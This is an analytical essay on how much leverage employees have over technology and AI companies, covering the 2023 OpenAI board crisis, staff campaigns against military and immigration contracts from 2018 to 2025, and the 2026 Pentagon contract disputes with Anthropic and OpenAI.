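On Monday OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and Altman return. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft team, and that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed an early copy, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of the day 747 of the 770, or 97 per cent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).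 ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos* put the number at 738. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit them.

The directors held out on Monday, but late on Tuesday Altman announced that he expected to return. OpenAI later confirmed him as chief executive, with a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. The staff had won their main demand within days, although D'Angelo stayed on from the old board. Sutskever had by then signed the letter and voted to bring Altman back. He testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

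Almost every term in the formula favoured the staff. Nearly the entire workforce (n) threatened to leave, Microsoft's offer made the threat credible (p), and the delay could have destroyed the company. The directors had little to weigh against this, because no revenue depended on keeping Altman out. Investors were trying to bring him back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object to his return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

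The threat may have been partly a bluff. Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes current and former employees who said so, and others who had felt pressure to sign. Employees who moved to Microsoft would have lost shares in OpenAI and a chance to sell some of them. Fortune (2023) reported that the share sale was very unlikely to go ahead unless Altman came back, so employees also had a financial reason to want him there. Even if only one signatory in ten had meant the threat, OpenAI would have lost about 75 people at once, and the directors had no way of knowing which ones.

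Many in the AI safety community had wanted the opposite result. The board existed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of commercial interests, and its directors had acted on a warning about safety. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter concluded that nearly all the staff opposed OpenAI's charter, the statement of its mission. The commenter also suggested that nobody would want to be one of the few who hadn't signed the letter if Altman returned.

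The signatories presented themselves as defenders of OpenAI's mission. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" and complained that the board had never clearly explained the dismissal. An employee could sincerely have believed that the board was endangering the company's work, including its work on safety.

Later events have given the board's supporters more evidence to cite. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded its Superalignment team, which had researched how to control extremely capable AI. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", Piedmont Exedra reported. Mira Murati, briefly chief executive during the crisis, testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI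 trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). None of this proves that OpenAI would have been safer without Altman.

A staff campaign to pause the training of new models would be much less likely to succeed, because V would be far larger and investors would probably side with management. Competitors might still hire the protesters, but would want them to build the same kind of system.

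### Leverage in 2026

A researcher who leaves one lab can strengthen a rival, which adds to the first lab's loss. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic to do much the same job. Lazzaro called Anthropic the main beneficiary of such moves and suggested that a company's safety record might come to matter more in recruitment.

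A safety-minded researcher at OpenAI may regard a move to Anthropic as an improvement, but a researcher who loses faith in Anthropic may see no better lab to join, and leaving the industry would mean giving up high pay and access to computing power. Anthropic may therefore be less likely to lose disappointed staff to a rival. But it probably depends more than other labs on recruits who believe what it says about safety.

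Research roles are also a small share of the labs' vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans*, counted the openings listed on the labs' own websites in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent, up from 17 and 18 per cent a year earlier. A vacancy may lead to several hires or none, so these figures do not describe the current workforce. But if hiring follows this pattern, a letter could gather many signatures but none from the people whose departure would delay a new model.

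Layoffs have weakened the position of ordinary technology workers. Current and former Google employees interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought they had much less influence than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who shares the reporter's surname and had resigned from Google over Project Maven, blamed cost-cutting and layoffs, and said Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff once used to organise. A DeepMind researcher spoke of using "the little leverage that exists" to press for more openness. Workers who fear unemployment may also become less selective about employers. When the industry's pandemic hiring boom ended, a third of the workers surveyed for Morning Consult's *Tech Workers Take Another Look at Defense in Light of Layoffs* had become more willing to consider defence employers.

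Owning shares in a lab can make its employees more or less willing to act. People who resign on principle may forfeit shares or miss a chance to sell them, which makes employees less likely to resign. In 2023 shares helped unite OpenAI's staff behind Altman's return, which would protect the shares' value. Employees who campaign for slower development will probably meet more resistance, because it may make their colleagues' shares less valuable.

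AI could reduce staff power further by doing more of a lab's work. If a model can take over part of a departing engineer's work, D falls. If labs need fewer engineers, each vacancy attracts more applicants, so R falls too, and people who fear they won't find another job are less likely to carry out a threat to leave. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already shrinking workforces across the industry and making resistance on the scale of the Maven protest harder to mount. Laura Nolan said companies wanted to redirect money into AI and thought it might even replace engineers. Both were critics of Google's military work and were trying to explain why a protest had so far failed, so their accounts are better evidence of how staff felt than of how many jobs AI had replaced.

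A lab's figures for the share of its code or research that AI produces are self-reported, and the lab is usually selling the same systems to customers. The figures also do not measure how many people the lab could lose without seriously disrupting its work. A model might write most of the code while the lab still depends on a few engineers to decide what the model should build and to notice its mistakes. Those engineers would gain leverage as their colleagues lost it. If AI systems later took over that supervision as well, the lab could lose even those engineers with little disruption, so employees who intend to use their leverage have a reason to do so early.

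## Staff campaigns against military and immigration contracts, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, employees at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce objected to their companies' work for the American government. Technology workers were harder to replace then. Google's employees won the best-known concession, over the drone programme Project Maven, and enough time has passed to see how long it lasted and who took over the work.

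### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI. American drones recorded more video than the military's analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Maven's software was meant to find people, vehicles and other objects in the footage so that analysts knew where to look. It worked badly at first. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that special forces in Somalia disconnected an early version because it was no use to them.

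Google joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor of ECS Federal, a Virginia company, under terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) provides the best evidence of the work's value. A member of Google's defence sales team wrote that the deal totalled $25–30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. The sales email also mentioned a budget of $250 million a year once the programme grew. The Intercept read this as Google's expected revenue, though the sender may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole project.

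The sales team also valued Maven for what it might lead to. The email called it "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which produced the JEDI contract. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification for government work, which the email called "priceless". Google's immediate income from Maven was about $10 million a year, while its parent company, Alphabet, had annual revenue of around $111 billion. Google could therefore easily give up the contract's income, but leaving Maven might hurt its chances of winning JEDI.

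Word of Project Maven spread inside Google in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in March. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the project and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

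Published counts of the signatures range from 3,000 to almost 5,000, mostly because people went on signing. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 on 4 April, and Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 in mid-May. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) put the total above 4,000 at the start of June. The highest figure, "nearly five thousand", comes from Tarnoff's *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon*, a sympathetic interview with one of the organisers published shortly afterwards. A safe figure is at least 4,000, just under 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000.

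Reports also differ on how many people resigned. Gizmodo counted about a dozen, after interviewing several of them and learning the contents of an internal document in which many had explained their decisions. Tarnoff wrote of "dozens", as did Kelleher (2018) in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, but neither gave details, so the lower number is more credible. One person who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer recommend Google to anyone, which would have worried a company competing for programmers.

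Google argued that its software flagged images for people to review and could save lives. It also said it was supplying only open-source software, which the military could have used without its help. A spokesman said most of the signatures dated from before the company had a chance to explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. But roughly another thousand people signed after that, while Greene and others were holding debates on the contract. More than 700 academics wrote in support of the employees. In mid-May Google was still defending its work.

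On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google would keep working on the project for another nine months. The Intercept (2018) reported the same day that Google had also made no promise to refuse other military AI contracts.

The emails about the contract's value had appeared in The Intercept only the day before. Google knew the article was coming because its spokeswoman had answered questions for it, so the dates do not establish whether pressure from staff or from the press was decisive. Staff and press also depended on each other, since many employees first learned of Maven from colleagues or news reports, and reporters relied on leaked internal emails and employees willing to talk. The case that the two together changed Google's mind is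 strong, because its sales team had expected the work to grow and its managers had defended the project for three months.

### The AI Principles and the JEDI bid

Google answered the second demand on 7 June, when Pichai published the company's AI Principles. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

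The principles were much narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. Google had described Maven as "non-offensive", so it could have argued that a second contract of the same kind complied. Its own reviewers also decided how the principles applied. The pledge was still a concrete concession, because it gave employees a published text against which to judge later projects.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, which campaigners often count as another success. Google said that it could not be sure the work would comply with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have, according to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. Firstpost supports the second reason, reporting that Google had provisional approval to handle government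 data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance. A spokesman added that Google would have bid for portions of the contract if the Pentagon had been willing to divide it among several companies, according to *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition* (pbokelly, 2018), a blog post quoting Bloomberg.

Google would have bid for part of JEDI, so it had not decided to stay out of military computing. It would probably have struggled to win the whole contract anyway, and citing its principles made the withdrawal look better to its staff. The protests may still have contributed indirectly to the withdrawal, if the loss of Maven slowed the certification that the sales team had prized, but no available evidence confirms this.

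### Who took over Maven

The project kept using Google's technology after Google left. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and Kraus reports that the Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. This ended in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google also continued to supply some computing power. According to The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior vice-president at Google, told staff in an email that the new contractor would use ordinary Google cloud services for part of the work and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this.

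Data Center Dynamics reported that two larger competitors also began related work, Microsoft in 2019 for $30 million and Amazon in 2020 for $20 million. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who now researches government contracts, found the agreements. They did not mention Maven by name, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* points out, and he inferred the connection from other parts of the same ECS Federal deals. Google's withdrawal may not fully explain Amazon's work, because the leaked 2017 emails show that Amazon already ran some computing for Maven.

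Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, gained the most. It began working with the Maven team on a new platform in 2018, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. The system combines drone, satellite and other data on a single map and helps officers choose targets. The ceiling on Palantir's contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the system now has about 80,000 users and says it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

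The protest may have delayed Maven. Kraus calls it a major setback and quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. The team member argued that better AI would otherwise have been ready to prevent the mistake. That claim depends on a long delay and a system good enough to spot the error. However, the use of Maven grew to more than 60 sites during the year of the protest. Employees who wanted no part in the work got most of what they wanted, but those who hoped to stop AI-assisted targeting did not.

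Smaller companies also had disputes. Clarifai, a New York start-up, worked on Maven too, and in January 2019 an employee, Liz O'Sullivan, wrote to its chief executive on behalf of a group of colleagues to ask whether its technology would be used in weapons and to seek a series of ethical commitments. He later told a staff meeting that Clarifai would probably supply technology for autonomous weapons, and she resigned the next day, according to *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019).

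### Google's return to defence work

For a few years Google was more cautious than its rivals. Marketplace (2020) reported that Google had mostly stayed out of large defence contracts, partly because of its employees. Poulson counted more than 5,000 subcontracts with American security agencies for Microsoft and several hundred for Google. Google had therefore never stopped doing security work, and such subcontracts were hard for employees to notice.

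The Pentagon abandoned JEDI in July 2021 and replaced it with a contract divided among several suppliers, as Google had wanted. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the new contract in December 2022 (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). The contract was worth up to $9 billion in total. Google had been absent from the Pentagon's main cloud contract for about four years, and its AI Principles were still in force when it returned.

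In February 2025 Google replaced its promises on weapons and surveillance with language about "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, justified the change by saying that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The company's explanation has some force, because AI had gone from a specialist tool to a general-purpose product with many military uses, but it doesn't show why a promise about weapons in particular had become out of date.

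The pledge had lasted about six years and eight months, almost as long as Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government. No law or contract required Google to keep it. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The Maven Smart System could eventually use those models, although CSIS says it is still unclear which companies' models it will use.

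### Google's search engine for China

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building Project Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would comply with government censorship. The project involved no government contract, but employees raised a similar objection, fearing that Google would help a state control and monitor its citizens. Data Center Dynamics observed that Dragonfly probably conflicted with several of the new AI Principles, including those on surveillance and human rights.

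About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical decisions. Two of them complained, in an email that Belfield quotes, that fighting each project separately was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Poulson, then a research scientist at Google, resigned over Dragonfly. In November several hundred employees publicly called on Google to cancel it. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project, and Google has not launched a search engine in mainland China since.

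Employees had many allies in opposing Dragonfly. Human rights groups organised protests, members of Congress from both parties criticised the plan, and the vice-president, Mike Pence, asked Google to abandon it. Google's privacy specialists had also objected that the project's managers had withheld information from them. Google could not count on any profit, because the Chinese government had not agreed to let it return. Dropping Dragonfly also pleased the American government, which Google had risked offending by giving up Maven. The employees' letters helped to make the project public and embarrassing, but it had so many other opponents that it might well have failed without the letters.

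### Immigration agencies and the police

In the summer of 2018 the Trump administration was separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, and employees began asking which technology companies supplied the agencies responsible. More than 300 Microsoft employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel a $19.4 million cloud contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticised the separations but kept the contract. Maldonado reports that he said Microsoft was supporting email, calendars and document management and had no part in separating families. That answer would satisfy an employee worried about direct participation, but not one who believed that ICE should get no help at all.

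More than 650 employees of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and staff, sent a letter asking their chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider the company's contract with Customs and Border Protection. Benioff also kept the contract. Salesforce then created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology, and told Maldonado that conversations with employees had led to it. The office may have influenced later products, but as a response to the letter it was closer to a symbolic concession.

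Two disputes in the autumn of 2019 concerned much smaller sums. Chef, a Seattle company whose software helps customers manage their servers, had an ICE licence worth about $95,000. When an activist drew attention to the licence, Seth Vargo, a former employee, withdrew code he had written that many of Chef's customers relied on, and their systems began to fail. Chef's chief executive first defended the contract, then announced within days that the company would not renew its agreements with either immigration agency and would give the year's revenue from those agreements to charity.

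GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code, faced a similar demand over an ICE licence worth about $200,000, which it had already renewed. In October its chief executive defended the renewal and promised $500,000 to charities helping immigrants. Around 150 employees then signed a letter asking GitHub to cancel, and several resigned, but it kept the contract. GitHub evidently did not need the money. Its managers argued that a company hosting code worldwide should not choose customers based on their policies. Conceding would have set a precedent for many other customers.

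Chef retreated more because of Vargo than because of a petition. His action immediately harmed Chef's other customers, who had no part in the dispute. He could do this because he had already left the company and controlled the code. Few employees of an AI lab could do anything similar, since the lab owns their work.

The American Civil Liberties Union revealed in May 2018 that Amazon had been promoting its Rekognition service to police forces, as Columbia Journalism Review noted. Rekognition can match a face in a photograph against a database. In June, Amazon employees wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop selling the service to law enforcement and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir, which worked for ICE. About 450 employees had signed the letter by October, but Amazon refused both demands.

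Two years later, in June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year. It extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Before the 2020 suspension, researchers had found that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer had set off protests across the United States. IBM announced its withdrawal from general-purpose face recognition two days before Amazon acted, and Microsoft followed a day after. Because three companies changed course in the same week, the protests were almost certainly the cause. The employees' letter may have prepared some managers for the decision, but it had not brought about a suspension on its own. Amazon made no similar concession over Palantir, and police forces could still buy face recognition from specialist companies such as Clearview AI.

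### Microsoft's army headset and Project Nimbus

Staff campaigns had the least success against the largest contracts. In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth up to $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for American soldiers, who would see maps and targets projected over their surroundings. In February 2019 more than 100 employees signed a letter demanding that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and set up an independent ethics board. They said they had not agreed to build weapons when they joined.

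Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company had already said that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. That offer addressed individual objections with little disruption to the project, and may have made a wider revolt less likely. In 2021 the army gave Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers testing the headset complained of headaches and nausea, Congress cut the funding, and in February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril, a weapons company, would take over the project. The product's difficulties, rather than the employees' letter six years earlier, led Microsoft to leave.

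In 2021 the Israeli government awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract called Project Nimbus. That October more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter asking both companies to withdraw from the contract and cut their ties with the Israeli military. They feared the technology would help Israel monitor Palestinians and expand settlements. A campaign called No Tech for Apartheid organised petitions and demonstrations. In April 2024 protesters occupied Google offices in New York and California, and Google then dismissed about 50 people.

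Google and Amazon have both kept the Nimbus contract. Google has said repeatedly that Nimbus is for ordinary ministries and is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work, which the campaigners dispute. Israeli officials said in 2021 that the terms prevented the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott or denying them to particular government bodies. Conceding to the campaign would therefore have exposed the companies to a legal claim as well as lost income. The campaign has made employees and the public more aware of the contract, but more than four years of protest had produced no known change in its terms by the end of 2025.

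### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft employees started a similar campaign in 2024, called No Azure for Apartheid after the company's cloud service. They wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. More than 1,000 people signed their petition, and protesters interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025. The following month, Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers.

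On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

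The press investigation was the more immediate cause. More than a year of staff protest had not persuaded Microsoft to withdraw any service, and the decision came seven weeks after the article. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its reporters had used information that Microsoft could not see because of its customer privacy commitments. He did not credit the protesters, but Microsoft had reason not to reward them, since some had occupied its offices in August.

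Employees may have contributed in two less visible ways. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and spoke to people inside the company, so some staff helped to produce the evidence even if the organisers did not. The campaign had already made Microsoft's Israeli contracts a public issue, which probably made the article harder to ignore. The concession covered only part of the work, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

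### What went with concessions

The table compares these campaigns. Staff numbers are approximate, and "share" means the proportion of the company's whole workforce that signed.

| Company and demand | Staff who signed (share) | Main means | Value of the work | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: cancel Maven, renounce warfare technology | 4,000 or more (5%) | Letter, about 12 resignations, leaks | $15m over 18 months, with hopes of much more | Contract not renewed; narrower pledge on weapons | Pledge lasted 6 years 8 months |
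| Google: end censored search for China | 1,400 (under 2%) | Letters, resignations, leaks | Speculative | Project terminated | Still in force |
| Microsoft: drop ICE | 300 or more (0.2%) | Letter | $19.4m | Refused | None |
| Salesforce: reconsider border agency contract | 650 (2%) | Letter | Not public | Refused; ethics office created | None on the contract |
| Amazon: no face recognition for police | 450 (under 0.1%) | Letter | Not public | Refused; suspended two years later | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
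| Microsoft: cancel army headset | 100 or more (0.1%) | Letter | $480m, later up to $21.9bn | Refused | None |
| Chef: drop immigration agencies | Unknown | Former employee withdrew code | About $95,000 for ICE | Contracts not renewed | Unknown |
| GitHub: drop ICE | 150 (roughly a tenth) | Letter, resignations | About $200,000 | Refused | None |
| Google and Amazon: leave Nimbus | About 400 at first (under 0.1%) | Letters, sit-ins | $1.2bn | Refused | None |
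| Microsoft: end Israeli military contracts | 1,000 or more (under 1%) | Petition, disruption, sit-ins | Not public for the disabled services | Some services to one unit disabled | Too recent to judge |

Five of these ten campaigns ended with a full or partial concession. The ten are among the most famous disputes in the industry, so that proportion does not show how likely a new campaign is to succeed.

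Contract size seems to affect whether companies give in. They kept both of the contracts known to be worth more than $400 million. They gave up Maven and Chef's licences, which were small, but Microsoft and GitHub refused to drop small contracts with ICE. Companies may be able to give up a small contract without being likely to do so, and the evidence on large contracts comes from only two cases.

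The share of employees who sign is a poor predictor of whether a campaign succeeds. The staff campaign against Google's Project Maven had the highest share of any at a large company and succeeded, which fits the idea that staff pressure works when enough people join in. But the GitHub campaign failed, although roughly twice that share of employees signed.

Concealment may be more important. In the disputes over Maven, Dragonfly and Unit 8200, journalists revealed something that the company had hidden or said it had found no evidence of, and all three companies made some concessions. In four of the five refusals, the company or its customer had already announced the work. Managers who have publicly defended a contract lose face by dropping it, while new facts give them a reason to change their decision. Employees also tend to be angrier about a secret. GitHub is an exception, because it refused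 even after news of its renewal leaked. With so few cases and so many possible explanations, the three successes could also be a coincidence.

All five concessions came when people outside the company were also applying pressure. At Amazon, and in Microsoft's dispute over Israel, staff had protested for more than a year without result until an outside event changed the company's position. Those two cases suggest that a staff letter alone is often not enough, but they offer little evidence on whether the outside pressure would have been enough without the staff. Salesforce and the companies in Nimbus also faced outside protests and did not change their positions.

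Even where campaigners won, the work often moved to other suppliers. Other companies took over Maven, police could buy face recognition elsewhere, and Unit 8200 reportedly had another supplier in mind before Microsoft announced its decision. Nobody seems to have established what the immigration agencies did after Chef left. Dragonfly is the clearest case of a project that ended without another company taking it over, perhaps because only Google had any use for a Chinese version of its search engine. Chinese users still had censored search from Baidu and Microsoft's Bing, though.

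## The Pentagon contracts of 2026 at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon made the same demand of several AI companies within a few months. This makes their responses easier to compare than those in earlier disputes, which involved different customers, sums and technologies.

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting" and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy.

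On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave all its AI contractors 180 days to accept an "any lawful use" clause, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by Turner, a former research scientist there. Such a clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, without limits set by the company.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was willing to do military work but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon gave it until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to drop these restrictions. Anthropic announced the day before that it would not drop them.

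On the Friday, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. He issued the formal determination four days later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude even outside their Pentagon work. He later dropped that claim, but Turner thinks it had already made businesses nervous about buying from Anthropic.

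The Pentagon argued mainly that an army that builds a model into its operations must be able to rely on the supplier not to make it refuse an order halfway through. At the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this, writing that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the department considered authorised. Some opponents of military AI are also uneasy about companies setting the limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that decisions about warfare were the duty of states and that she was worried to see private corporations making them. She was just as worried about models with few safeguards.

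Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported the company in a court filing in October. They wrote that Hegseth had announced his decision and supplied the reasons afterwards. They warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get the company blacklisted.

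The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the San Francisco case and no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the majority held that the law in its case depended on what the company did, whatever its motives.

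Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges delayed the effect of their decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and it was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

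The Pentagon has been removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The removal has been slow and incomplete. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, partly to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. The former officials also pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities.

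Anthropic's managers set the limits themselves, and there is no sign that employees had to force the decision on them, so the company's refusal is not evidence that staff pressure works. The pressure came from the Pentagon, as the customer. It has not changed Anthropic's terms so far, although the company has lost its defence business as a result.

Anthropic's limits can be judged by the tests applied to other companies. They had lasted almost nine months by late November, but the contested work moved to a rival on the day of the exclusion. The limits were also narrow. The one on surveillance protected only people in the United States, and neither limit stopped Claude from helping officers choose targets. Anthropic may not be able to tell whether the military respects the limits. When Bloomberg asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used Claude in an air strike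 that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

In the days before Anthropic's deadline, employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to keep the Pentagon from moving to another supplier by publishing a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was trying to win over each company by making it fear that the others would give in, and they asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Several hundred people signed, far more from Google than from OpenAI.

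OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but it signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

The next day OpenAI defended the agreement and published its main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It argued that the military needed good AI as its potential adversaries adopted the technology, and that the deal might ease the dispute between the government and the labs. OpenAI also said that it opposed the "supply chain risk" label and had asked the Pentagon to settle with Anthropic and offer every lab the same terms.

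OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. The model would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI could operate its own safety systems, and not on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI staff with security clearance would be involved. The contract referred to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at the time, and OpenAI argued that later changes to them could not loosen the contract.

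Critics focused on the words "all lawful purposes", which gave the Pentagon the general permission it had wanted from Anthropic. OpenAI's customers and employees protested over the weekend, and on Monday 2 March the company published additional terms. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". The table shows what the additions changed.

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Additions of 2 March |
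|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | No specific term | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with such data |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | No specific term | The Pentagon affirms that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
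| Autonomous weapons | The model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No change |
| Surveillance of foreigners abroad | No specific ban | No change |

The term on purchased data was the most useful addition. Data brokers sell records of people's movements, purchases and internet use. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy these records and analyse them with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law would not have prevented this, but the new term forbids it if the monitoring is deliberate.

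A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" in that condition was a "get out of jail free card". For example, an agency might collect Americans' messages while searching for a foreign suspect and then say it had not meant to.

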